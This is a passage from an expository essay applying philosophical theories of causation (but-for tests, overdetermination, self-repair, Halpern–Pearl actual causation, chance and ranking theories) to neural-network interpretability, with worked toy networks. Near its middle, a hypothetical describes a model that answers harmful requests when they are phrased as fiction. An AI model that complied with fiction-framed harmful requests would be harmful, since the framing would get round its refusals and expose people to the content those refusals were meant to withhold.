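The doubts also apply when researchers conclude more from a patching experiment than it can support. The experiment shows that changing some set of components changes the behaviour, but researchers often report that they have found *the* mechanism. Joshi and colleagues point out that this adds claims of necessity and uniqueness. Researchers can test necessity on a given input by ablating the components, although they have to specify what else they hold fixed. To establish uniqueness, they would have to rule out every other set of components that could do the same job, which no single rerun can do. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers,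 Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the methods supported.

### Causes that duplicate each other

Even with perfect reruns, the but-for test can miss causes. Consider a second small network, which outputs 1 whenever at least one of its inputs is 1:

h1 = ReLU(a)
h2 = ReLU(b)
y = ReLU(h1 + h2) − ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

The second term stops y from rising above 1, so we call this the saturating network. On the input a = 1, b = 1, both hidden units equal 1. The table gives the result of setting either or both to 0.

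| Units set to 0 | ReLU(h1 + h2) | ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit is a but-for cause of y = 1, although y would be 0 if both were removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, which Mueller takes from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The but-for test implies that neither rock broke the bottle, which is hard to accept.

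Mueller argues that such cases, although rare in everyday life, should be common in networks. Many neurons in a layer act at the same time, and engineers can often remove a large share of a network's weights without much loss of performance. One neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, and on a narrow set of prompts both might make the model more likely to name a country. If either neuron is enough to produce that output, ablating one neuron at a time will identify neither as a cause.

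But this argument rests on plausibility, and Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one has a measurable effect. If a network tolerates pruning, much of it is unnecessary for performance, but that doesn't show that two components are each sufficient for the same output.

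Mueller argues that the problem persists in a different form when activations are continuous and causes are not all-or-nothing. Suppose we replace the saturating output with the smooth function y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 6(h1 + h2) − 3. With both units at 1, y is almost 1. Removing one unit lowers y by about 0.05, and removing both lowers it by about 0.95. Each unit has a detectable effect, but it is only about a twentieth of the joint effect. Researchers who keep only components with effects above 0.1 would drop both units, and Mueller notes that most methods end with a cut-off of this kind.

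Testing combinations of components would solve the problem in principle. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test. Mueller therefore recommends using more varied inputs and injecting activations where a component is normally inactive. In the saturating network, setting h1 to 1 on the input a = 0, b = 0 raises y from 0 to 1. Injection finds a unit that ablation missed, but it only shows what h1 can do on a different input, not what it did on the original one.

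### Backups and self-repair

The but-for test also fails when one cause would have stepped in for another. Suppose Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and we can build it into a network with a main unit m and a reserve unit r:

m = ReLU(a)
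r = ReLU(a − m)
y = m + r

On the input a = 1, m is 1, r is 0 and y is 1. If we set m to 0, r rises to 1 and y stays at 1. Ablating m therefore does not change the output, although m supplied all of it in the unaltered run.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found a partial version of this in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The model followed the design of Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word's position separately. Both add their results to a running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total.

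Each part's importance was measured in two ways on the same 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the part's output contributes to the logit of the top-scoring token when it is put through the model's final read-out on its own. The total effect is the change in that logit when the part's output is replaced with its outputs on 15 other prompts and all later layers are allowed to respond.

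For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that rely on it. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one part at a time and measured the direct effects of all the later ones again. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late MLPs, which normally push the top token's logit down, also compensated by pushing it down less when the attention parts had raised it less.

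Even in the middle layers, where the repair was strongest, the two responses together restored only about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also very regular, with a linear fit between it and the ablated part's direct effect explaining 92% of the variance at layer 23. Because the repair was partial, a but-for test that takes the exact logit as its outcome would still detect the ablated parts, but it would underestimate their effects. A test that checks only whether the top token changed could miss the parts altogether.

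Researchers had already seen backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small and attributed it to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. The DeepMind model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for the effect. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident and so favour networks that tolerate the damage. They measured whole layers in one model and did not establish how often single heads or directions have backups.

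Backups are easier to find than duplicates. A researcher who has found m can keep it ablated and repeat the search, and r will then have a clear effect. With two duplicates, the first search finds neither, so the researcher has no feature to keep ablated for a second search.

### Dependence along a chain

To handle pre-emption, Lewis counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences leads from C to E, even when E does not depend on C directly. Suppose m now reaches the output through a relay, n = ReLU(m), so that y = n + r. On the input a = 1, the output depends on n, because setting n to 0 leaves r at 0 and gives y = 0. The relay in turn depends on m. Lewis's rule therefore makes m a cause of y = 1, as intuition suggests, even though setting m to 0 still leaves y at 1.

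The same rule gives a strange result in another of Hall's examples. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, so under Lewis's rule the boulder caused the hiker to survive. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Counterfactual dependence is not transitive, because C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

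Galles and Pearl prove something similar for their permissive notion of relevance. They compare irrelevance with the absence of paths in a causal graph, where a set of variables Z intercepts X from Y if every route along the arrows from X to Y passes through Z. Interception obeys a few axioms, for example that adding variables to Z never opens a route. Causal irrelevance in a deterministic model satisfies all of them except transitivity. With nothing held fixed, transitivity means that if no route leads from X to Y, then for any other variable A, either no route leads from X to A or none leads from A to Y.

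Their counterexample is itself a small network. Two inputs, c and d, are each 0 or 1, and

x = c
w = x + 2d
y = 1 if w is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise.

Changing x changes w by 1, and changing w can change y, for example by moving w from 0 to 3. But changing x never changes y. When d is 0, w is 0 or 1 and y is 0 either way, and when d is 1, w is 2 or 3 and y is 1 either way. This result depends on x being limited to 0 and 1, since setting x to 5 would change y when d is 0. So a route from one variable to another in a causal graph does not guarantee that the first is relevant to the second, but if there is no route, the first is irrelevant.

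Mueller expects non-transitive chains to be the normal case in neural networks. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that a chain from A through B to C is transitive if A can bring about every value of B and B lies on every route from A to C. A single neuron rarely meets either condition, because each neuron takes input from many others and a hidden layer with n neurons has n routes through it. Mueller suggests that the whole running total at the end of a layer could serve as a bottleneck through which all influence must pass, but a bottleneck alone doesn't guarantee transitivity. In Galles and Pearl's example, w lies on the only route from x to y, and the chain is still not transitive because x can change w only a little. A chain that doesn't meet Halpern's conditions may also be transitive, so researchers have to test each chain from end to end.

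Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had mapped the features behind its ability to continue a numbered list. Their map included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no arrows led into it, because they had kept only features with a large enough effect on the final prediction. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's own activation as the outcome. The new map included features for particular numbers in the lowest layer, then features for lists of numbers, then for increasing lists. These help explain how the model recognises a sequence, even though the original search had discarded them. The new map was also longer and less tidy, and it included features that respond to numbers inside citations, perhaps only because the sample of text happened to contain many citations.

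### Holding part of the network fixed

Because of self-repair, McGrath and colleagues are unsure whether to attribute an effect to the layer that produced it in the intact network or to the layers that compensate when that layer is ablated. They suggest that Halpern's work on actual causation might help. Halpern repeats the but-for test while holding some of the other variables at their actual values.

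*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Had she been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. Had her credit been good, the bank would still have rejected her without looking at it. Neither her sex nor her credit is therefore a cause under the but-for test. But Alice never had a credit check, so she did not fail one. If we hold fixed that she did not fail a check and suppose that she is a man, she gets the loan, so her sex is a cause of the rejection.

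Halpern and Pearl revised their definition several times. The most recent version, which Halpern published in 2015, applies to a causal model, a particular input, an outcome, and a set of variables X with values x. X = x is an actual cause of the outcome if three clauses hold:

1. **AC1.** On this input, X has the values x and the outcome occurs.
2. **AC2.** There are alternative values x′ for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables, such that the outcome does not occur when we set X to x′ and hold W at the values it actually has on this input.
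3. **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of X satisfies the first two clauses.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

Suppose the outcome in the network with the reserve unit is that y is at least 1. If we set m to 0 and hold r at its actual value of 0, then y is 0, so m = 1 is an actual cause. The reserve unit's value, r = 0, is not a cause, because raising r can only raise y. This agrees with the intuition that Suzy's rock broke the bottle, and it answers McGrath and colleagues' question in favour of the layer that produced the output in the intact run. Their direct effect, which holds every other layer at its actual value, is one of the tests that AC2 allows. The definition also correctly implies that the boulder is not a cause of the hiker's survival, because without the boulder the hiker survives whatever we hold fixed.

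The saturating network is a harder case. Suppose the variables are h1, h2 and y, and the outcome is y = 1. Setting h1 to 0 leaves y at 1, whether or not h2 is held at its actual value of 1. The same is true if h1 and h2 are swapped. Setting both to 0 makes y equal to 0, so the actual cause is the pair h1 = 1 and h2 = 1. Halpern calls each member "part of a cause" and, by convention, treats parts of causes as causes.

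But the output formula contains two further ReLU units, s1 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and s2 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), with y = s1 − s2. Suppose we count these as variables too. On the input a = 1, b = 1, s2 is 1. If we set h1 to 0 and hold s2 at 1, then s1 falls to 1 and y = 1 − 1 = 0. So h1 = 1 is now an actual cause by itself, as is h2 = 1, and the pair fails AC3 because it is no longer minimal. Adding s1 and s2 to the list of variables has changed which causes we find, although the weights and the input are the same.

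The definition can also be too broad. In the earlier network with the cancelling unit, where w = ReLU(x) and y = x − w + a, let a = 0 and x = 5, so w = 5 and y = 0. If we hold w at 5 and set x to 0, y falls to −5. So x = 5 is an actual cause of y being at least 0, even though x is never negative in this network and y would therefore be 0 for every possible value of x if we let w change with x. Actual causation is still narrower than Galles and Pearl's relevance, because it concerns a single input and allows us to hold other variables only at their actual values.

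### Degree of responsibility

A yes-or-no verdict gives a unit with one duplicate the same status as a unit with a hundred. Chockler and Halpern proposed a graded measure in 2004, the degree of responsibility. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, use a simplified version for variables with two values. It relies on a different test from AC2, one in which other variables may move away from their actual values. A variable's value is a cause of the output if there is a set of other variables, called a witness, such that

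- changing the witness, or any part of it, leaves the output the same;
- changing the witness together with the variable changes the output; and
- the witness contains no more variables than it needs.

The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the size of the smallest witness. If the value is not a cause, its responsibility is 0.

In the saturating network with two-valued units, the smallest witness for h1 is h2. Setting only one of them to 0 doesn't change y, but setting both to 0 does, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If ten such units were all active and any one were enough for y = 1, each would have a responsibility of 1/10. A but-for cause needs no witness and has a responsibility of 1. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues note that, for two-valued variables that don't influence each other, this test picks out exactly the parts of causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition.

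They developed the measure to evaluate software that explains predictions. An earlier benchmark counted an input as relevant only if changing it alone would change the output, so neither input counted as relevant in "True or True". Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that both matter. Each input has a responsibility of 1/2.

For formulas in which each variable occurs once, they compute responsibility in two passes. Take "(a or b) and c" with all three true. The first pass goes from the inputs to the output and counts how many inputs must change to reverse each part. Reversing "a or b" takes two changes, and reversing c takes one. The second pass goes from the output back to the inputs and counts how many other inputs must change along with each input to reverse the output. Changing c alone makes the formula false, so its responsibility is 1. Changing a makes it false only if b changes too,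 so a and b each get 1/2. The three values sum to 2, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Running time grows in proportion to the formula's length, but formulas that repeat variables required a brute-force search whose running time grows exponentially.

The measure depends on the number of variables and not on the size of their effects. Two duplicates get 1/2 each even if one has a far larger weight. The measure is also harder to apply to hidden units than to true-or-false inputs, because a unit with a value of 1 could have had countless other values, and k can depend on which of them the researcher allows.

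### Computing actual causes

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* presents an algorithm that finds every minimal actual cause of a network's prediction. Its variables are yes-or-no properties of the input, linked by a causal model that the user supplies. In a loan example, the properties are high income, negative cashflow, high expenses, unsecured exposure and having a guarantor. High expenses without a high income can produce negative cashflow, so changing one property may change others before the network receives them. The network outputs a risk of 0.66, above the cut-off of 0.5, and the algorithm searches for the sets of properties that caused the high-risk label.

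In a candidate explanation, each property has one of three roles: it belongs to the possible cause and takes its opposite value, stays at its actual value, or follows the causal model. For 28 properties, this gives 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations. To avoid checking them one by one, the algorithm leaves some roles undecided and calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output across all the remaining combinations. If the bounds show that the label never changes, it discards the group. If they show that the label always changes, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it assigns one more role and repeats the calculation for each resulting group. It tries smaller candidate sets first and skips any set that contains a known cause, so the causes it finds are minimal.

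With a limit of 180 seconds per case, the algorithm found all minimal causes in models with up to 28 properties, and it finished about two thirds of the cases with 30 properties. Most test cases (68.7%) had more than one minimal cause, so an explanation that gives only one will often omit others. In a case study of a US food-assistance programme, ignoring the links between properties more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under the causal model.

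These causes are all properties of the input. The algorithm uses hidden units only to compute the prediction and never considers them as possible causes. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also model a network as inputs connected directly to an output. The Halpern–Pearl definition itself allows hidden units as variables, as the small networks above illustrate, but an exact search over them would be far larger. There are about 5 × 10⁶⁸ ways to assign one of three roles to each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, even with only one alternative value per head.

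Urbaniak and colleagues avoid the exhaustive search by sampling which variables to hold fixed and averaging the results, which gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. They acknowledge that if only a rare choice of fixed variables reveals a dependence, finding it by sampling can take as much computation as checking every choice. Their method also uses the variables of a causal model that an analyst has written or trained, so anyone applying it inside a network would first have to choose the features.

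An exact search is feasible for a short list of hidden features. For the 13-head circuit that Asiaee tested in GPT-2 Small, it would mean checking about 1.6 million combinations for one prompt, again with one alternative value per head, and a model of that size can run that many forward passes. However, the causes found would depend on the choice of those 13 heads as the variables. In the saturating network, adding two variables turned one joint cause into two separate ones.

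## Causes as raisers of chance, and whether a deterministic system has chances

Many causes only make their effects more likely. Plenty of smokers never develop lung cancer and some non-smokers do, yet smoking causes lung cancer. Hans Reichenbach in the 1950s and Patrick Suppes in 1970 therefore defined causes by probability. In their theories, an event C is a candidate cause of a later event E if

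P(E | C) > P(E | not C).

This inequality also holds between events with a common cause. A storm is more probable when a barometer is falling, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm, because low pressure causes both. Suppes therefore rejects a candidate cause if some earlier event screens it off from the effect, meaning that given the earlier event, the candidate doesn't change the probability of the effect.

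In 1986, David Lewis proposed that an event E depends causally on an event C if the chance of E just after C occurred was higher than it would have been had C not occurred. This test rules out the barometer as a cause of the storm without an extra clause, since holding its needle still would not have changed the chance of a storm.

### Holding the input fixed

Once we fix the input to a deterministic network, we can't compare the conditional probabilities, for the same reason we couldn't for h2 in the exclusive-or network. If C and E both occur, P(E | C) is 1, but P(E | not C) is 0/0, which is undefined, because not C has probability 0. Glynn (2010) states in *Deterministic Chance* that, in general, the inequality P(E | C) > P(E | not C) can hold only if the chance of C lies strictly between 0 and 1.

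We could try to repair the definition by comparing P(E | C) with the unconditional probability P(E), as *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato 2015) does. Both terms then have values, but both equal 1, so no feature ever raises the probability of anything. List and Pivato also mention the option of treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them as ratios. P(y = 0 | h2 = 0) could then have a value on the input a = 1, b = 1, even though h2 is never 0 there, but we would have to supply that value. If we suppose that the formula for h2 no longer holds and everything else stays the same, y is 2 and the probability is 0, which is the same result that the intervention do(h2 = 0) gives.

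Varying the input gives h2 = 0 a positive probability, but this solves only part of the problem for these theories. The input is an earlier event that screens off every hidden feature from the output, so Suppes's extra clause rules out all hidden features as causes of the output. Spohn, in *Direct and Indirect Causes*, instead requires a direct cause to raise the probability of its effect given everything else that happened before the effect. For h2 = 1, this means holding fixed a = 1, b = 1 and h1 = 2. That combination never occurs with h2 = 0, so the output's probability given h2 = 0 is again 0/0. Spohn avoids the problem by assuming that every combination of values has a positive probability, which is false in a deterministic network.

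Lewis's version does give an answer. On the input a = 1, b = 1, the chance of y = 0 is 1. If h2 had been 0, y would have been 2, and the chance of y = 0 would have been 0. In a deterministic network, an event that occurs always has a chance of 1. Without the candidate cause, its chance would have been 0 if the event would not have occurred, and 1 if it still would have. Lewis's version therefore reduces to the but-for test, and it misses both units of the saturating network for the same reason that test does.

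Sampling seems to restore the difference between the two tests. The earlier model that scores two tokens 2 and 0 gives the first a probability of 0.88. Suppose again that ablating some feature would lower this to 0.5. If the model produces the first token, the feature raised that token's chance by 0.38 whether the sampling code drew 0.3 or 0.7, whereas the but-for test gave different results for those two draws. However, computers usually get such numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that computes them from a starting value called the seed. Once we fix both the seed and the prompt, every token has probability 0 or 1, and Lewis's version reduces to the but-for test again. Whether 0.88 is a chance therefore depends on whether a deterministic process can have chances.

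### The case against deterministic chance

In *Deterministic Chance?*, Schaffer (2007) argues that a deterministic system can't have chances other than 0 and 1. Many functions obey the rules of probability, but in his view only a function that plays the role of chance counts as chance. He describes this role through six connections, which Glynn, and also List and Pivato, restate roughly as follows.

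1. **Credence.** If we know that an event has a chance of x, and our other information bears on the event only through its chance, we should believe in the event to degree x. Lewis called this the Principal Principle.
2. **Possibility.** An event with a chance above 0 happens in some possible world that has the same laws and the same history so far.
3. **Time.** Only future events can have chances other than 0 and 1.
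4. **Intrinsicness.** If two runs of an experiment are exact duplicates, the chances in them are the same.
5. **Laws.** The laws and the history so far together entail the chance.
6. **Causation.** A chance that explains how a cause led to its effect must concern an event between the two in time.

Schaffer finds that intermediate chances in a deterministic world conflict with chance's connections to credence, possibility and laws. Suppose someone claims that on the input a = 1, b = 1, the exclusive-or network has a 0.5 chance of returning 0. Anyone who knows the input and the formulas should be certain that it returns 0, so the 0.5 chance is a bad guide to belief. A 0.5 chance of any other result would require a possible run with the same input and formulas but a different output, and there isn't one. Finally, the formulas and the input entail that y is 0, so no law can give that output a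 chance of 0.5. List and Pivato add that the connection to time fails too, at least on their formal definition, because in a deterministic system the past settles every later event.

Glynn thinks the sixth connection is too obscure to be a platitude and replaces it with the idea that causes tend to raise the chances of their effects. He then uses this idea to argue against Schaffer. If the only chances are 0 and 1, the inequality between conditional chances never holds, so no cause in a deterministic world raises the chance of its effect. This argument is weak here because it assumes that causation involves chance-raising. It also depends on conditional chances, since in Lewis's version a cause can raise a chance from 0 to 1.

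### Chances at a higher level

Glynn's main reply is that an event can have different chances at different levels of description. His example is a cross between two pea plants, each with one dominant and one recessive version of the genes for shape and colour. Mendel's laws give the offspring a 3/4 chance of round peas and a 1/4 chance of green ones, so the chance of peas that are both round and green is 3/16. If physics is deterministic, the exact arrangement of particles at the moment of crossing gives the same outcome a chance of 0 or 1. Glynn holds that these chances are compatible because chance depends on the level of description as well as the event, the world and the time, just as an event can have one chance on Monday and another on Tuesday.

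He then restates the connections that Schaffer thinks fail. The history and the laws *of a given level* entail the chance at that level. An event with a positive chance at that level must be compatible with the history and that level's laws, though deeper laws may rule it out. Someone who knows only the history and the laws of genetics should be 18.75% confident of getting round green peas. The laws of physics aren't permissible evidence in applying this rule, because they provide information about the outcome other than through its genetic chance.

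Schaffer could insist that an outcome is possible in the relevant sense only if it is compatible with all the laws. Glynn answers with a case in which physics is not quite deterministic. Suppose the plant will have round green peas unless an astronomically improbable quantum event occurs. The genetic chance that it won't have them is 0.8125, and Schaffer's principle allows this because the quantum event is possible. If we remove that tiny possibility, the principle requires the chance to drop to 0, although nothing relevant to genetics has changed. This is a good reason to doubt that the intermediate chances in genetics depend on physics being indeterministic.

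The reply needs probabilistic laws that hold in deterministic worlds, and Glynn takes his account of laws from Lewis. On this account, the laws are the regularities that follow from whichever system of statements best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit with what happens. From physics alone we can derive what follows from each arrangement of particles, but not how probable the arrangements are when two pea plants are crossed. Adding a rule that assigns those probabilities makes the system a little more complicated and much more informative. Schaffer objects that adding the exact initial state of the universe would be more informative still, because in a deterministic world the system would then entail every detail of history. Glynn answers that even this system would not describe what happens in general types of situation, such as crosses between pea plants.

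List and Pivato worry that someone could still dismiss higher-level chances as expressions of ignorance. In reply, they define a system as deterministic if every history up to a given time has only one possible continuation. They then group the system's exact states into coarser ones. Histories that differ in their exact states may be identical in the coarse description up to some time and diverge later, so the coarse description can be indeterministic even if the exact one is deterministic.

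List and Pivato's worked example is a number s between 0 and 1 that changes at each step. If s is at most 1/2, the next number is 2s; otherwise it is 2 − 2s. Starting from 1/7, the sequence is 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7 and so on. Suppose we record only a letter at each step, A if the number is at most 1/2 and B if it is larger. This sequence then begins A, A, B, B, A. Knowing that the first letter is A doesn't tell us the second, because starting numbers up to 1/4 lead to A and those between 1/4 and 1/2 lead to B. After t steps there are 2^t possible sequences of letters, each produced by an interval of starting numbers 1/2^t long. List and Pivato therefore give every sequence the same chance, so the letters behave like tosses of a fair coin.

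For List and Pivato, a probability reflects only ignorance if it becomes 0 or 1 once we know the complete history so far *at the level in question*. If a gambler has already thrown two dice behind a screen, an observer's probability of 1/36 for a pair of ones reflects only ignorance, because the history at the level of dice includes the result. Before the throw, the history at that level leaves the result open, so 1/36 can be a chance. The exact positions of the molecules are not available at the level of dice, and List and Pivato regard mixing the levels of dice and molecules as a category mistake.

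Bhogal's *Difference-making and Deterministic Chance* gives a different reason to accept such probabilities. Scientists explain why an ice cube melted by citing the warm water it was dropped into. They leave out the positions of its molecules, even though these make a difference, since a few extremely rare arrangements would have made the ice grow. Bhogal proposes that good explanations cite what makes *enough* of a difference, as measured by robustness and precision. The robustness of an explanation of B by A is the proportion of possible worlds with B in which A explains B. Its precision is the proportion of possible worlds with A in which A explains B. Citing the exact arrangement of molecules gives an explanation with perfect precision but very low robustness, whereas citing the warm water gives one that scores well on both.

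There are infinitely many possible worlds, so these proportions need a measure of how much each set of worlds counts. Bhogal suggests the measure physicists use in statistical mechanics and argues that its usefulness in explanation is a reason to regard it as objective. He concedes that this argument isn't conclusive, since a different theory of explanation might not need that measure. He also doesn't insist on calling the resulting probabilities chances.

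### Levels inside a network

It is easy to find a level in a network if any grouping of states will do. Take the layers of the exclusive-or network as the times, and describe the input by a alone and the hidden layer by h2 alone. After a = 1, there are two continuations: h2 = 0 followed by y = 1, and h2 = 1 followed by y = 0. Suppose that each has a chance of 1/2. Then P(y = 0 | h2 = 1) is 1 and P(y = 0 | h2 = 0) is 0, so h2 = 1 raises the chance of y = 0, and the original definition works. (After a = 0, h2 is certain to be 0 and the comparison is undefined again.)

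But List and Pivato's test is too easy to pass. The probability of 1/2 passes because the complete history at this level is just a = 1, which leaves the outcome open, and b is missing from that history only because we left it out. A researcher could turn ignorance of any part of the input into chance by choosing a description that omits that part. List and Pivato accept something close to this consequence, since they say that chances relative to a level don't depend on whether the level itself is objective. Their account makes higher-level chance consistent with determinism, but it doesn't settle which level an interpretability researcher should use.

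Glynn also requires that many different lower-level states be able to realise each of a level's properties, and that facts at the level be able to explain one another with little reference to lower-level facts. The description in terms of a alone fails the second condition, because b matters to the output as much as a does. A description in terms of human concepts does better. Many different prompts count as harmful requests, and many different replies count as refusals, so a regularity such as "the model refuses 95% of harmful requests" could belong to a level of its own.

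The 95% refusal rate may not be a law. By Glynn's criteria, laws support claims about what would have happened, are confirmed by their instances, and provide explanations and predictions. Mendel's ratios meet these criteria and held up in experiments with 29,000 plants. The 95% could be much less stable. Suppose the model answers harmful requests when they are phrased as fiction and refuses all others, and 5% are phrased as fiction. If users start phrasing half of them that way, the refusal rate falls to 50%, even though the model hasn't changed. The better candidate for a law is then the exceptionless rule that the model refuses harmful requests unless they are phrased as fiction. Under this rule, each harmful request has a chance of refusal of either 0 or 1.

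A further question is what fixes the probabilities. In the example with A and B, List and Pivato appeal to symmetry and acknowledge that other chances would also satisfy the six connections. The dynamics give some support for 1/2 as well. After many steps, the starting numbers that lead to A and those that lead to B form very thin alternating bands, so almost any smooth distribution of starting numbers gives A about half the time. The exclusive-or network has four inputs and no such mixing, so the chance of h2 = 1 after a = 1 is the share of inputs with a = 1 in which b is also 1. Bhogal's scores also depend on how common each input is. If h2 = 1 explains y = 0 whenever both occur, its precision is 1, but its robustness is 1/2 when all four inputs are equally common and 1/10 when the input a = 0, b = 0 is nine times as common as a = 1, b = 1. Statistical mechanics provides no measure over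 prompts, and probabilities taken from data depend on the choice of dataset.

The token draw is the strongest candidate for chance in a language model. A good pseudorandom generator scatters its results so thoroughly that about 88% of draws fall below 0.88 for almost any unsystematic choice of seeds. A level of description that includes the prompt and the tokens but not the seed therefore has stable probabilities, and the sampling code explains them. If Glynn is right about genetics, these probabilities are plausibly chances. Lewis's comparison then applies to features, because ablating a feature can change the chance of a token. The comparison of conditional probabilities still doesn't apply, because the prompt fixes every feature before the draw.

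Even so, higher-level chances are less useful for studying a network than in genetics. Glynn concedes that someone who knew all the laws and the whole history of a deterministic world should probably follow the fundamental chance, which is 0 or 1. Unlike a plant breeder, a researcher who has recorded the prompt, the weights and the seed is in that position, and can find out what the model will produce by running it.

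### Ranks of disbelief

Spohn's theory of deterministic causation has the form of a chance-raising theory but replaces probabilities with whole numbers. In Spohn (2006), in *Causation*, a ranking function κ gives each complete combination of values a rank of 0 or more, and at least one combination has rank 0. The ranks measure disbelief. A combination with rank 0 might be the actual one as far as the believer is concerned, and a higher rank means firmer disbelief. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any combination in which it is true. The rank of B given A is

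κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A),

and the degree of belief in B given A is

β(B | A) = κ(not B | A) − κ(B | A).

A positive β means that the person believes B, a negative β means that they disbelieve it, and 0 means that they do neither. Because conditional ranks use subtraction where conditional probabilities use division, ranks can be conditioned even on an event that the person is sure did not happen, as long as its rank is finite.

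Huber, in *Lewis Causation Is a Special Case of Spohn Causation*, paraphrases the resulting definition. C is a direct cause of E if both occur and

β(E | C and H) > β(E | not C and H),

where H is everything that happened before E, apart from C. (Spohn also requires C to come before E.)

To apply this to the exclusive-or network, we need a ranking. One simple choice is to rank each combination by how many of the network's formulas it breaks. Let the input be a = 1, b = 1, so that H is a = 1, b = 1 and h1 = 2. For simplicity, suppose y can only be 0 or 2.

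| h2 | y | formulas broken | rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | the one for y | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | the one for h2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | both | 2 |

Given h2 = 1, y = 0 has rank 0 and y = 2 has rank 1, so β(y = 0) is 1 − 0 = 1. The lowest rank with h2 = 0 is 1, so we subtract 1 from the ranks in the last two rows. Given h2 = 0, y = 2 then has rank 0 and y = 0 has rank 1, so β(y = 0) is 0 − 1 = −1. Since 1 is greater than −1, h2 = 1 is a direct cause of y = 0. We kept the input fixed throughout and needed no probabilities, but we had to treat a broken formula as merely disbelieved. If it had infinite rank, κ(not C and H) would be infinite and the comparison would again be undefined.

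In this example, comparing ranks gives the same result as the but-for test. Huber shows that if ranks also measure how far possible worlds are from the actual one, then, under some further assumptions, every case of Lewis's counterfactual dependence satisfies the inequality, with a positive number on the left and a negative one on the right. The inequality can also hold when both numbers are positive, which is how Spohn's theory handles overdetermination.

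The saturating network outputs 1 when either hidden unit is active, and on the input a = 1, b = 1 both are. If we again count broken formulas, β(y = 1) is 1 whether h1 is 1 or 0, so h1 is not a cause. Suppose instead that each unit's contribution to the output can fail separately, and we count those failures. With both units active, two failures are needed to make y equal to 0, so β(y = 1) is 2. With h1 at 0, one failure is enough, so β(y = 1) is 1. On this count h1 = 1 is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is h2 = 1.

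The weights and the input don't determine which of these rankings to use. Spohn accepts that his definition is relative to a believer's ranks and to a chosen set of variables, and he then tries to make the ranks objective. Huber thinks this attempt fails and prefers to start with objective ranks, understood as distances between possible worlds. Applying Huber's approach to a network still requires a reason to measure distance by broken formulas rather than by failed contributions, and whether h1 caused the output depends on that choice.

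## Taking the probabilities from the inputs or from the interventions

If we let the input vary, we don't need a ranking. Each of the exclusive-or network's four inputs has probability 1/4, so h2 = 0 has probability 3/4, and we can count how often y takes a given value when h2 = 0. The resulting probabilities, whether or not they are chances, are well defined for any value that h2 takes on some input. But they depend on whether we observe the value of h2 or set it.

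### Observing a feature and setting it

If we observe that h2 = 0, the input must be one of the first three in the table, and y is 1 on two of them, so P(y = 1 | h2 = 0) = 2/3. If we set h2 to 0, all four inputs remain possible and the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so P(y = 1 | do(h2 = 0)) = 1/2. For h2 = 1, both probabilities are 0, because the only input that naturally makes h2 equal to 1 gives y = 0, and setting h2 to 1 on every input gives −2, −1, −1 and 0.

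The gap between 2/3 and 1/2 comes from the input a = 1, b = 1. Observing h2 = 0 rules this input out, whereas setting h2 to 0 keeps it and makes the network return 2 for it. Observing h2 also gives us information about h1, because both units depend on a and b. The average of h1 is 1 over all four inputs, and setting h2 doesn't change it, but the average over the inputs with h2 = 0 is 2/3.

The table adds the probabilities of y = 0.

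| | h2 = 0 | h2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P(y = 1), h2 observed | 2/3 | 0 |
| P(y = 1), h2 set | 1/2 | 0 |
| P(y = 0), h2 observed | 1/3 | 1 |
| P(y = 0), h2 set | 1/4 | 1/4 |

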